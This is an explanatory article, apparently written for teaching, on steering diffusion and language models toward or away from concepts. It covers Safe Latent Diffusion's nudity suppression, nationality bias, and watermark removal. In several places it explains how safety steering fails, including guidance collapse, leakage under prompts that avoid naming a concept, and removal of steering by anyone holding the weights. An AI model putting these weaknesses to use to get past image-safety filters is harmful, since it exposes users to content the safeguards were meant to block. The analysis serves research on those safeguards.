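# Limits of Concept-Based Steering in Generative Models

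## How concept-based steering works and where it can fail

Concept-based steering means steering a generative model towards or away from a concept while it generates. A generative model is a neural network that produces new images or text after training on many existing ones. A concept is any property that an output can have or lack, such as nudity, a watermark, a horse or a toxic tone. A trained network has some pattern of internal activity that goes with horses, for example, and this pattern is called the concept's representation. An operator steers the model by strengthening or weakening the representation, without changing the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

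Steering is appealing because it needs no new training and the operator can switch it off for the next request. But it can work only with the model's own representation, and its problems begin with that dependence.

### From noise to image

Much of the work on steering images concerns diffusion models, currently the leading kind of text-to-image generator. In training, a program takes a picture x₀ with its caption and mixes it with random noise ε in a known proportion:

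x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t rises, so a low t gives a slightly grainy picture and a high t gives almost pure static. The network receives the noisy picture, the value of t and the caption, and has to output the noise that went in. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, over an enormous number of pictures. (Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, learned from a collection of more than two billion captioned images.)

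Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network for another prediction. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), the steps are small because predicting all of the noise at once is extremely hard. Thirty steps is typical, though some newer models need only four. The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings. In many models, cross-attention layers then pass this information to the parts of the picture it concerns.

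Every step therefore depends on one noise prediction. Changing that prediction slightly at each step produces a different final image.

### Guidance and negative prompts

The standard way to change the prediction is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they delete the caption from a random share of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the program combines them:

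ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(∅) is the prediction for an empty prompt, ε(p) the prediction for the user's prompt p, and s the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the prompted prediction. Above 1, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the result moves past the prompted prediction and away from the unprompted one. Users generally want this because it makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, though the pictures are somewhat less varied. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(p) − w · ε(∅), which matches the formula above when s = 1 + w.

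A prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose that for one of them, the network outputs 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for the user's prompt, and the scale is 7. All the steering comes from the difference of 0.1, which is multiplied by the scale and added to the empty-prompt output to give a guided value of 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

Ho and Salimans show that if the two predictions were perfect, the difference between them would point (up to sign and scale) in the direction that makes the noisy picture more recognisable as an instance of the prompt. It would act like the signal from an image classifier, without using one. Real networks are imperfect, and they warn that the difference need not match the signal from any actual classifier. Still, this is the sense in which guidance uses what the model has learned about a concept.

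Pushing away from a concept takes more than the word "without". Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a mustache, for which Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw the mustache, because its text encoder handles negation badly. Image generators therefore offer a second line, the negative prompt, into which the user types "a mustache". In the common recipe, which Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, set out, the negative prompt n simply takes the place of the empty one:

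ε̂ = ε(n) + s · [ε(p) − ε(n)]

Suppose the network outputs 0.25 for the negative prompt. The guided value becomes 0.25 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.6, down from 0.9. The formula amplifies the difference between the user's prompt and the unwanted concept. Ban and colleagues suggest that this deletes an object when the negative prompt's prediction places it in the same spot as the positive prompt's, so the subtraction cancels the two. If the predictions line up too late, the object has already formed and only its details change.

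Other versions still start from the empty prompt and subtract the unwanted concept's difference, ε(n) − ε(∅), from the usual sum. One example is Safe Latent Diffusion, a method for keeping sexual and violent content out of Stable Diffusion's images.

### Steering vectors

Guidance works on the network's output, while a steering vector works on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The idea is to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then add or subtract some amount of it during generation.

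The simplest method comes from work on language models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Adding the difference to the activations for a new prompt shifts the text towards affection.

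A single pair gives a noisy direction, since the two words differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over many pairs instead. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one matching the behaviour under study (flattering the user, for instance) and one matching its opposite:

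v = average over all pairs of [a(positive example) − a(negative example)]

where a(·) stands for the activations at the answer letter. Whatever the two halves of a pair have in common drops out of the subtraction, which is why they should differ in one thing only. The operator then adds a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive multiplier to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls this difference of means the most widely used method.

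Image models allow nearly the same procedure. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, generate pictures from "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", record the cross-attention outputs for both, average them over the regions of the picture, and subtract. They do this for every such layer and every denoising step, so a single concept gets a whole set of vectors. To suppress the concept, they replace the activation h of each image region with

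h′ = h − β · ⟨v, h⟩ · v

where v has length 1 and the dot product ⟨v, h⟩ measures how much of the concept the region already contains. With β = 1 the formula deletes the whole component of h that lies along v. A further rule leaves a region alone when the measured amount is negative, so a patch of sky should pass through untouched while the baroque drapery changes.

Where the steering is applied depends on the model. Newer image generators such as Flux have no separate cross-attention layer, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adds or subtracts its vectors in the part of the network that carries the text, and scales the steering by how closely the prompt resembles the concept. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) freezes the weights and, instead of using contrasting pairs, searches for the vector that best helps the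 network predict the noise in images of the wanted combination of concepts. It then measures reachability, the share of outputs that contain the combination.

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a roughly straight direction in the activations, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. This assumption holds often enough to be useful, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that it can fail when concepts share a direction, when the direction changes with context, or when no straight direction exists. Even a good direction must be applied at the right strength. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) explain in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* that steering too weakly produces no visible change, while steering too strongly starts to alter things the user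 didn't ask to change.

### Before, during and after

Steering, which acts during generation, is one of several ways to stop a model from producing a concept. Data filtering removes examples from the training set before training starts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, changing its weights. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) also lists methods that rewrite weights directly by formula. In output checking, a separate classifier or a human reviewer examines the finished output and can withhold it. Stable Diffusion shipped with an output checker.

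The order matters because the methods differ in what they leave in the model. If filtering works, the model never learns the concept. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so anyone who downloads it gets the changed version. Steering leaves the concept in the weights, as Konovalova and colleagues say of their own method, which they intend for models that a provider runs on its own servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can omit the steering. An output checker doesn't change the generator, but it has its own learned representation of the concept, so it can in principle catch something for which the generator has no usable signal.

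Fine-tuning can have the same weaknesses as steering. Some fine-tuning methods train the model on negative guidance from a frozen copy of itself. If that guidance carries no information about a concept, the model has little to learn from.

### No signal, or too much of it

Steering fails outright when the model gives no usable signal for the concept. In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose the negative prompt names something the model has never connected with any particular look. The network's prediction for it will be about the same as for the empty prompt, 0.2, so the formula returns 0.9, the same value as without a negative prompt. This can happen even with common concepts. If thousands of training pictures contain something their captions never mention, a model may learn to draw it without learning its name.

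Steering vectors have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. If adding the concept's name to a prompt barely changes the activations, the difference between activations with and without the name is mostly noise. Many methods then rescale this difference to the same length as a meaningful vector. The operator ends up steering the model at full strength in an arbitrary direction.

A signal can also vanish even when the model represents the concept well. Jain and colleagues point out that under the common negative-prompt formula, the guided prediction differs from the negative one by s times the gap between ε(p) and ε(n). If a user finds a prompt that never mentions nudity but produces the same prediction as "nudity", the gap is zero. In the running example, both values are 0.3, so the formula returns 0.3, which is the prediction for the concept it was meant to avoid. They call this guidance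 collapse, and their fix starts from the empty prompt, so that a collapse produces an unprompted picture. When a suppressed concept returns under prompts that do not name it, this is called leakage.

Steering can also fail when the signal works but changes other concepts along with the intended one. Two concepts are entangled when they share part of their representation, so that changing one changes the other. The loss of concepts that should have been kept is called collateral damage, and the projection formula shows how large it can be. Let v and d be unit vectors, with v the direction for an unwanted concept and d the direction for one worth keeping. If they are at right angles, deleting v leaves d unchanged. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, deleting v leaves d with only 0.6 of its length. Lowering β preserves more of d, but also more of the unwanted concept.

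Some of the damage from steering comes from carelessly chosen examples. Ekin and Gandelsman describe an age direction built from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man", which changes a person's gender along with their age. Better pairs fix this without changing the model. Other damage comes from steering at the wrong time. Koulischer and colleagues object that ordinary negative prompting applies a constant scale even when the image is nowhere near the unwanted concept. They instead vary the scale with the estimated probability that the concept is appearing.

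### Learned association and overlap in meaning

What remains, after careful examples and careful timing, is entanglement in the model itself, and it has two sources.

A learned association comes from concepts appearing together in the training data. Schramowski and colleagues report one in Stable Diffusion between the word "Japanese" and nudity, which they trace to the images found online for such terms. Nothing about being Japanese implies nudity, so a training set with enough ordinary photographs of Japanese people would weaken the link or prevent it from forming. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately create such associations using two concepts that always occur together, then add images that contain only one of them to test when the model can tell them apart.

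Overlap in meaning comes from features that the concepts really share. A horse and a donkey both have hooves, a mane, a long muzzle and a similar build. More photographs may teach a model to attend to the ears, but the two animals' bodies will still look alike in any accurate collection. A model that can draw donkeys has therefore learned most of what it needs to draw horses. Any method that suppresses horses by suppressing their shape will also make the model somewhat worse at drawing donkeys. Researchers have tried to measure such overlap with what they call an entanglement coefficient.

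Many pairs of concepts are linked by both sources. Grey hair goes with old age because hair turns grey as people age, and perhaps also because photographers and caption writers favour grey-haired people when they want to depict old age. Researchers can't tell from the activations alone how much each source contributes, because either could produce a cosine similarity of, say, 0.8. They have to change the training data and see whether the link weakens.

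## Nudity and nationality in Stable Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues first released Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2022, for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. That model's training images came from LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web. The collection's creators had labelled possibly inappropriate images but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too. The model could draw nudity very well, and it sometimes did so for prompts that never mentioned it.

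SLD suppressed most of this content but was less successful at weakening the model's association between nudity and particular nationalities, above all Japanese. Steering made nude images much rarer for every country, but the countries' ranking by the frequency of such images stayed roughly the same.

### The safety term

SLD adds a third noise prediction to the two that ordinary guidance needs, so each step takes about 50% more computation. The extra prediction is conditioned on a text c that describes what to avoid. The default text, which operators can edit, lists twenty terms, including "hate", "sexual", "nudity" and "cruelty". Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* for the released version shows the same list preceded by "an image showing".

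The guided prediction becomes

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ]

where γ is the safety term:

γ = μ · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

The factor μ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the concept's difference to subtract. Since most of a picture has nothing to do with nudity, the program computes μ separately for each of the thousands of numbers in a prediction.

SLD subtracts the concept only at numbers where ε(p) − ε(c) is less than a threshold λ, and sets μ to 0 everywhere else. At the selected numbers, the user's prompt is assumed to be leading the picture towards the concept. The SLD paper calls the threshold the method's most important setting and recommends a value between 0 and 0.03.

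Where steering does apply, the safety scale k determines its strength:

μ = min(1, k · |ε(p) − ε(c)|)

The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", and so does the pseudocode in the appendix. That must be a slip. With "max", the factor could never fall below 1 and would keep growing with the safety scale, whereas the authors write that they clip it to avoid damaging the picture, and that a larger scale only sets more of the values to 1. The code agrees with the text. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the released program to another software framework, cuts the factor off at 1.0. (The command for this reads "max=1.0", meaning an upper limit, which may be where the slip came from.)

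Two more settings control timing. During a warm-up of δ steps, the program computes the safety term but does not apply it, so that the layout of the picture can form as usual. Momentum then carries steering over from one step to the next. It adds a multiple of a running average ν to the safety term:

γ_t = μ · [ε(c) − ε(∅)] + m · ν_t

ν_{t+1} = b · ν_t + (1 − b) · γ_t

The average starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up. If the network keeps moving the same part of the image towards the concept, the correction there grows. This helps with content that fills much of the image and has taken shape before steering begins.

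### One number, worked through

Suppose that for a single number in the prediction, the network outputs 0.10 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the user's prompt and 0.32 for the unwanted concept. The guidance scale is 7.5, the threshold 0.01 and the safety scale 1000, which are the defaults in the released code. Ordinary guidance gives

0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60

With SLD, the program first compares the prompt with the concept. The difference is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, which is below the threshold, so steering applies. Multiplying the size of the difference by the safety scale gives 20, and the cap reduces this to 1. The safety term is therefore the whole of 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. Leaving momentum aside, the guided value is

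0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05

The prompt no longer shifts this number, and the result is slightly past the unprompted value of 0.10. Under the misprinted formula, the factor would have stayed at 20 and the result would have been −31.4, and values like that ruin the image.

Momentum strengthens the correction. The defaults are m = 0.3 and b = 0.4, with a warm-up of ten steps. If the three predictions stayed the same during the warm-up, the safety term would climb from 0.22 towards 0.22 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.31. The guided value at the first steered step would then be about −0.75. Real predictions change from step to step, so the build-up is usually less regular.

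Now suppose the model has no usable representation of the concept, so its prediction for the concept text is also 0.10. The bracket in the safety term becomes 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, and the guided value returns to 1.60. Raising the safety scale to 5000 has no effect because it multiplies zero. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, and momentum only averages a series of zeros. No setting of SLD therefore changes the image. Schramowski and colleagues accept that their method depends on what the model has learned, so they advise against removing all inappropriate images from training data.

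The formula has two other weaknesses that don't come from missing knowledge. One resembles the guidance collapse that Jain and colleagues found in negative prompting. If the prompt and the concept produce identical predictions, μ is zero and the safety term vanishes. A user who typed the concept text itself as the prompt would therefore get no safety steering. In practice the match has to be very close, since at a safety scale of 1000 a difference of 0.001 already brings μ to 1.

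The other comes from the sign of the comparison. If every prediction in the example had the opposite sign, the network would output −0.10, −0.30 and −0.32. The prompt would still lead towards the concept, but ε(p) − ε(c) would be +0.02, which is above the threshold, so SLD would leave this number alone. With a threshold of 0.025, SLD would change it. Raising the threshold may make SLD so much stronger partly because it brings in cases like this.

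### Testing SLD on real prompts

To measure how well SLD works, Schramowski and colleagues built a benchmark called I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords such as "bullying", "suicide" and "nudity", and took up to 250 prompts for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories. Most of them look harmless as text, and an automated toxicity filter flagged only 1.5%. Blocking prompts that contain bad words would therefore have stopped very few of them.

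The researchers generated ten images for every prompt under each setting and passed them to two image classifiers. The table gives the share of images that at least one classifier flagged, along with the main parameters of SLD's four presets.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Flagged, all categories | Flagged, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | 39% | 35% |
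| Negative prompt only | – | – | – | – | 18% | 12% |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 23% |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 14% |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 9% |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 6% |

The strong setting cuts the overall share by two thirds. The paper's claim that negative prompting does worse than SLD holds only for the two stronger presets. A negative prompt with the same list of terms slightly outperforms the medium preset. The medium preset still gives finer control, since negative prompting tends to change the whole picture. SLD also leaves the negative prompt free for the user's own purposes.

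At the maximum setting, the two methods are similar. The threshold is so high and the safety scale so large that μ is 1 nearly everywhere, which reduces SLD's formula to ε(∅) + s · [ε(p) − ε(c)]. The common negative-prompt formula differs only in starting from ε(c) instead of ε(∅). In the worked example, again without momentum, SLD gives −0.05 and negative prompting gives 0.17. The authors observe that the two methods often produce similar pictures, but the classifiers flagged twice as many images under negative prompting, so either the starting point or the momentum must matter a good deal.

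The 9% at the maximum setting may be mostly false positives. One of the two classifiers, Q16, learned from pictures that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to praiseworthy, and it flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false-positive rate is roughly as high as the figures for the maximum setting, so the classifiers would have flagged about 9% of the images even if none had been inappropriate. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the maximum setting removed nearly all the inappropriate images or left a few per cent.

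False alarms affect the other rows too. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless images and catch all the bad ones, the true share falls from about 33% without SLD to about 4% at the strong setting. These corrections are rough because the false-positive rate may differ between settings, but they suggest that SLD's relative effect was larger than the raw figures show.

The averages also don't show how SLD performs on the worst prompts. If a user tries 25 of the benchmark's prompts, the worst one is expected to yield 96% flagged images without SLD and 72% at the strong setting. False positives inflate these figures too, because taking the highest of 25 results also selects the classifier's worst mistakes. Even so, a method that cuts the average by two thirds can evidently have almost no effect on some prompts.

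For sexual content, the researchers relied mainly on the second classifier, NudeNet, and counted only exposed genitals. An image of a woman in a bikini therefore counts as a complete success, even if the prompt asked for nothing of the kind. The researchers noticed that SLD's medium setting often turns a nude figure into one in a bikini, while the stronger settings produce something more like a dress. The weak setting may leave nudity in an oil painting unchanged.

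SLD appears to reduce picture quality only slightly. FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ as a group from real photographs, rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the maximum setting (lower is better). Human judges still rated the image with SLD as equal or better in about 63% of comparisons, but that figure includes ties, so it would be above half even if the judges had no preference.

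### From the training images to the steered model

The nationality experiment examines the association between nudity and nationality in the training data, in the model, and in the model with steering. Schramowski and colleagues chose 50 countries and used a phrase such as "japanese body" or "nigerian body" for each.

The researchers first used CLIP, a network that converts text and images into comparable lists of numbers, to retrieve the 100 images closest to each phrase from the English part of LAION-5B. Of the images for "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across the countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the highest shares. CLIP, which itself learned from web images, selected these pictures, so the figures do not estimate how many of the pictures of Japanese people in LAION-5B show nudity.

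Then they gave the same phrases to Stable Diffusion as prompts and generated 100 images for each country. They used the same random seeds for every country, so each set of images started from the same noise. More than 75% of the images for Japan contained exposed genitals, compared with an average of 35%. European, Asian and Oceanian countries generally had higher rates than African and American ones. Prompts about American bodies tended to produce charts comparing average body shapes.

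The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous phrase. Someone who searches the web for "japanese body" might expect lightly dressed people, a body-shape chart or even a flag, and the model has to produce one of these. The 35% average is therefore a poor measure of how often Stable Diffusion drew nudity in everyday use. The comparison between countries is more informative, because the prompts differ only in the nationality they name.

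Finally, they repeated the experiment with SLD at the strong setting.

| Stage | Nude images, Japan | Nude images, average of 50 countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images nearest to the phrase | 90% | 22% | 4.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | over 75% | 35% | at least 2.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SLD | 12.0% | 9.25% | 1.3 |

SLD reduced the number of nude images by about three quarters overall and by even more for Japan, which brought Japan close to the average. But the ranking of all 50 countries by their share of nude images remained similar to the ranking without SLD.

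### Why the ranking survives

A steering method can remove most of the nudity from generated images and leave the relative differences between countries unchanged. For example, if three hypothetical countries have nude shares of 80%, 40% and 20%, and steering removes nudity from three quarters of the nude images in each, the shares become 20%, 10% and 5%. The gap between the highest and lowest shares shrinks from 60 percentage points to 15, but the order stays the same and the highest share is still four times the lowest, because every share fell by the same factor.

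Steering would change the order only if it affected the countries differently. If it removed 95% of the nude images for the first country and 75% for the other two, the shares would be 4%, 10% and 5%, and the first country would have the lowest share.

SLD's safety term is not designed to even out differences between nationalities. The concept text mentions nudity but no nationality, and the program subtracts the same concept whatever led the picture towards it. The link between the word "japanese" and nude bodies stays in the network's weights. A country name that leads to nudity more often without SLD will usually still do so with it.

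Schramowski and colleagues measured the resemblance between the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's places in the two rankings. If every country keeps its place, all the differences are zero and the coefficient is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, it is close to 0. An equal proportional cut would have given 1, but the researchers found 0.52, which is very unlikely to be chance with 50 countries.

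SLD cut some countries' rates proportionally more than others. Cutting every rate by the same proportion would have left Japan at about 20% instead of 12%. Part of the change in ranking is probably noise. With 100 independent images per country and a true rate near 9%, chance alone would typically move a country's result by about three percentage points in either direction. Many countries must have ended up within a few points of each other, so errors of that size could change their order. The correlation between the underlying rates may well be higher than 0.52.

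By the same arithmetic, Japan's remaining excess over the average, 2.75 points, could be due to chance. The evidence that the association survived comes from all the countries together, not from Japan alone.

The experiment also can't show what replaced the nude images. SLD tends to put a bikini or a dress on the figure, and the classifier doesn't distinguish a swimsuit picture from a body-shape chart. The count therefore wouldn't reflect the difference if "japanese body" still produced posed young women in swimwear while "u.s. american body" produced charts. The difference between countries after steering could be greater than the nudity figures suggest.

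Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD can help reduce such biases, but that someone has to identify them first and the training data also needs work. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images from its training set, but a weaker form of the association remained.

### Newer image models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is now an old model, and developers have since put much more effort into choosing their training data. Audits from 2025 and 2026 still find similar associations in newer systems, but most of the measurements concern gender. There is less evidence on nationality and bare skin, and none of these audits repeats the count of nude images across 50 countries.

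The link between women and exposed skin has persisted through several versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 images, half with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half with 3.5 Medium, from prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Asian woman", varying the adjective, gender and race. Both versions showed more bare skin on women than on men around the neck, shoulders and cleavage, whatever the adjective. A detector for sexual content also flagged women more often. The link persisted in version 3.5 even though its developers had curated the training data more carefully, using such detectors to filter it and adding machine-written captions.

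The detector's figures are weaker support than they seem because, as Doh and colleagues acknowledge, detectors of this type tend to flag pictures of women more readily than pictures of men. The researchers' own observations about bare skin come from looking through the images. Prompt wording can also have an influence. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), negatively worded prompts led to pictures with higher ratings for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, regardless of the subject's gender.

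Such associations can also enter a system after its initial training. Many developers improve an image generator, or select among its outputs, using reward models, which are networks that score an image for quality or for how well it fits the prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which image features raise these scores. They froze the weights of three fast image generators, including SDXL-Turbo, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the image's score. The prompts were ordinary, such as a photo of a woman holding a phone.

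Optimising images for a reward model called PickScore raised the share that a classifier labelled sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Clothed figures gradually lost their clothes as the score rose. Two other reward models changed the subject's apparent race. After optimisation, a classifier labelled the subject White in more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people. Both results depend on automatic classifiers, which are themselves biased. But each result compares pictures before and after optimisation, so a classifier's constant bias towards one group can't easily explain the change.

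The experiment shows that a higher quality score can mean more nudity. A developer could filter the training images thoroughly and then bring some of the association back by selecting pictures that people supposedly prefer. The experiment adjusted only the starting noise, so it doesn't show how far a generator drifts when its developers use the same scores for fine-tuning.

The closest recent match to the Japanese result is *Imagining the Far East* (2025), a study of how people perceive pictures of East Asian women from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Many participants felt uneasy about how the women looked. The researchers classed 64 of the reported problems as sexualisation and feminisation, and 15 of these concerned revealing clothing such as low-cut tops and miniskirts. Other participants complained that the systems drew young women by default. The study is evidence that the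 people concerned notice the problem, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the systems sexualise East Asian women more than other women.

Another example comes from *Culture in Action* (2025), which examined how image models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX and Qwen-Image, depict social activities in different countries. For celebrations in Brazil, the three features the models exaggerated most were Brazilian flags, favela backgrounds, and people in bikinis and swimwear. For China, the exaggerated features were red lanterns, silk robes and pagoda roofs. Some Brazilian celebrations do involve little clothing, so the connection isn't purely an accident of the data, but the audit found that the models show it too often.

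The language of a prompt can have an effect similar to naming a country. *SoS* (2026) checked images against a published list of national stereotypes and found that FLUX images from prompts in Chinese contained 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China. Images from prompts in Finnish contained none of those listed for Finland, but the list has few Finnish entries, so this doesn't show that the models treat Finnish neutrally. A list of human stereotypes will also miss associations that only the model has. Stable Diffusion put trees into more than 68% of its images for Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests.

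The nationality experiment is also harder to repeat on commercial systems. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), earlier audits by Balestri found that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. If such a system produced no nude images for any country, moderation might be the reason, and the underlying image model could still have the association.

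Many of these systems also rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. A language model expands the user's words into a longer description, and users of the web versions generally can't see the result or switch the rewriting off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and added 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. To measure how much the place changes the rewritten description, they turned each description into an embedding e and computed

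markedness = 1 − cos(e(no place), e(place))

The score is 0 when the two descriptions mean the same thing. Some difference is desirable, since living rooms do vary, so the researchers looked at which places' descriptions the rewriting changed most. Descriptions for the United States stayed closest to the version that named no place. Those for non-Western and non-English-speaking places changed far more, and the added words came from a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary that recurred across unrelated topics.

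That alone doesn't prove that the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, because the image model might have produced them anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore took original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 and gave both to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same and used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They conclude from this comparison that the rewriting itself causes some of the stereotyping. In a system that rewrites prompts this way, the language model would already have added the stereotype before a safety term like SLD's took effect.

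## Watermarks that a model draws but cannot find by name

SLD reduces nudity because Stable Diffusion has learned what the word "nudity" refers to. The model can also draw watermarks, the logos and lines of text that picture agencies print across their previews, but it hasn't learned to connect them with the word "watermark". *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 put watermarks in 11% of its images for a set of prompts that didn't ask for them, including one for an advertisement for a two-bedroom flat. With negative prompting, the figure was still 11%.

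They call any concept that appears without being in the prompt an implicit concept. The term covers two different problems. A prompt can lead to nudity without naming it, but the model still has a usable representation of the word "nudity" that steering can subtract. The model seems to have no such representation of the word "watermark". Later work doesn't always use the term for both problems. The "implicit concept erasure" in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) concerns prompts that lead to nudity or violence without naming either.

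### Two tests of the word

Liu and colleagues first checked whether asking for a watermark produces one. Across 1,000 images, the correlation between having the word in the prompt and having a watermark in the picture was −0.08, where 1 would mean that watermarks appear exactly when the prompt asks for them and 0 would mean no relation. Watermarks were slightly less common when the prompt asked for them, and the word accounted for less than 1% of the variation (0.08² = 0.0064).

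The paper also gives a p-value of 0.21, which can't be right if the 1,000 images are independent, because a correlation of this size would then have a p-value of about 0.01. The error hardly matters in practice, since nobody could use this word to get watermarked pictures on request.

The other test looks inside the network, at cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, the network compares every region of the unfinished picture with every token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of one). It turns the comparisons into weights:

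A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each row of Q is a list of d numbers describing one region of the picture, and each row of K is a list of the same length for one token. The softmax function makes the weights for each region positive and scales them to add up to 1. The region then takes in information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. The weights of a single token over all regions form a map of where that token influences the picture. For "cat", the map should be brightest over the cat.

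Liu and colleagues show that, in a picture of a Hawaiian volcano, the last cross-attention layer's map for the word "watermark" did not mark the watermark's location. Negative prompting and SLD gave much the same map as the plain model, and Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method, also missed the watermark. The 1,000-image test is more convincing than this example, which covers only one picture and relies on attention weights, which are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

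### Why the usual methods fail

Negative prompting and SLD can't remove watermarks if the network's prediction for the word "watermark" is mostly unrelated to the watermarks it draws. SLD's safety term probably wasn't zero, since FID rose from 9.05 to 9.87, but its changes to the pictures mostly didn't affect the watermarks.

Fine-tuning has the same problem if the model has to supply its own examples. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) generates images for the unwanted concept and then trains the model to move away from them. If the images for "watermark" contain watermarks no more often than any others, the training moves the model away from whatever else is in them. Forget-Me-Not weakens the attention between the unwanted word and the picture, which achieves little if that attention never fell on the watermark. Other methods need pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and such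 pairs can't be generated with a word that doesn't affect whether the concept appears.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions are the cause. Many training pictures contain watermarks, but their captions describe only the subject, such as a flat or a volcano. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs, half of them watermarked, with captions that never mentioned the watermarks. The share of watermarked outputs rose from 11% to 30%, even as FID improved. Training sets with more watermarks led to more watermarked outputs. These runs varied the pictures but not the captions, so they can't show how much leaving watermarks out of the captions contributed. The next section describes a controlled test with coloured shapes that does vary the captions.

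### Geom-Erasing, step by step

Their remedy, Geom-Erasing, brings in the missing information from outside:

1. A separate detector examines every training image. For watermarks, this is a classifier from LAION, whose activations also indicate roughly where the watermark is.
2. If the detector's confidence passes a threshold, the program adds the concept's name to the caption.
3. The program divides the picture into a grid, by default 32 squares by 32, and has a new, invented word for each square. It adds the words for the squares that the watermark covers, up to 72 of them, to the caption.
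4. Training then proceeds on the new captions in the usual way, by predicting noise.
5. At generation time, the name and a selection of location words go into the negative prompt. Since watermarks are unwanted everywhere, the program picks these words evenly or at random from the whole grid.

Liu and colleagues also weight the training loss. This is meant to make the watermarked squares count for less, but the formula they print makes them count for more. For a watermark covering 72 of the 1,024 squares, their chosen setting gives those squares a weight of about 3.3 and the rest about 0.8. Perhaps they swapped the two cases when writing the formula down. The weighting makes little difference to the watermarks, as the results below show.

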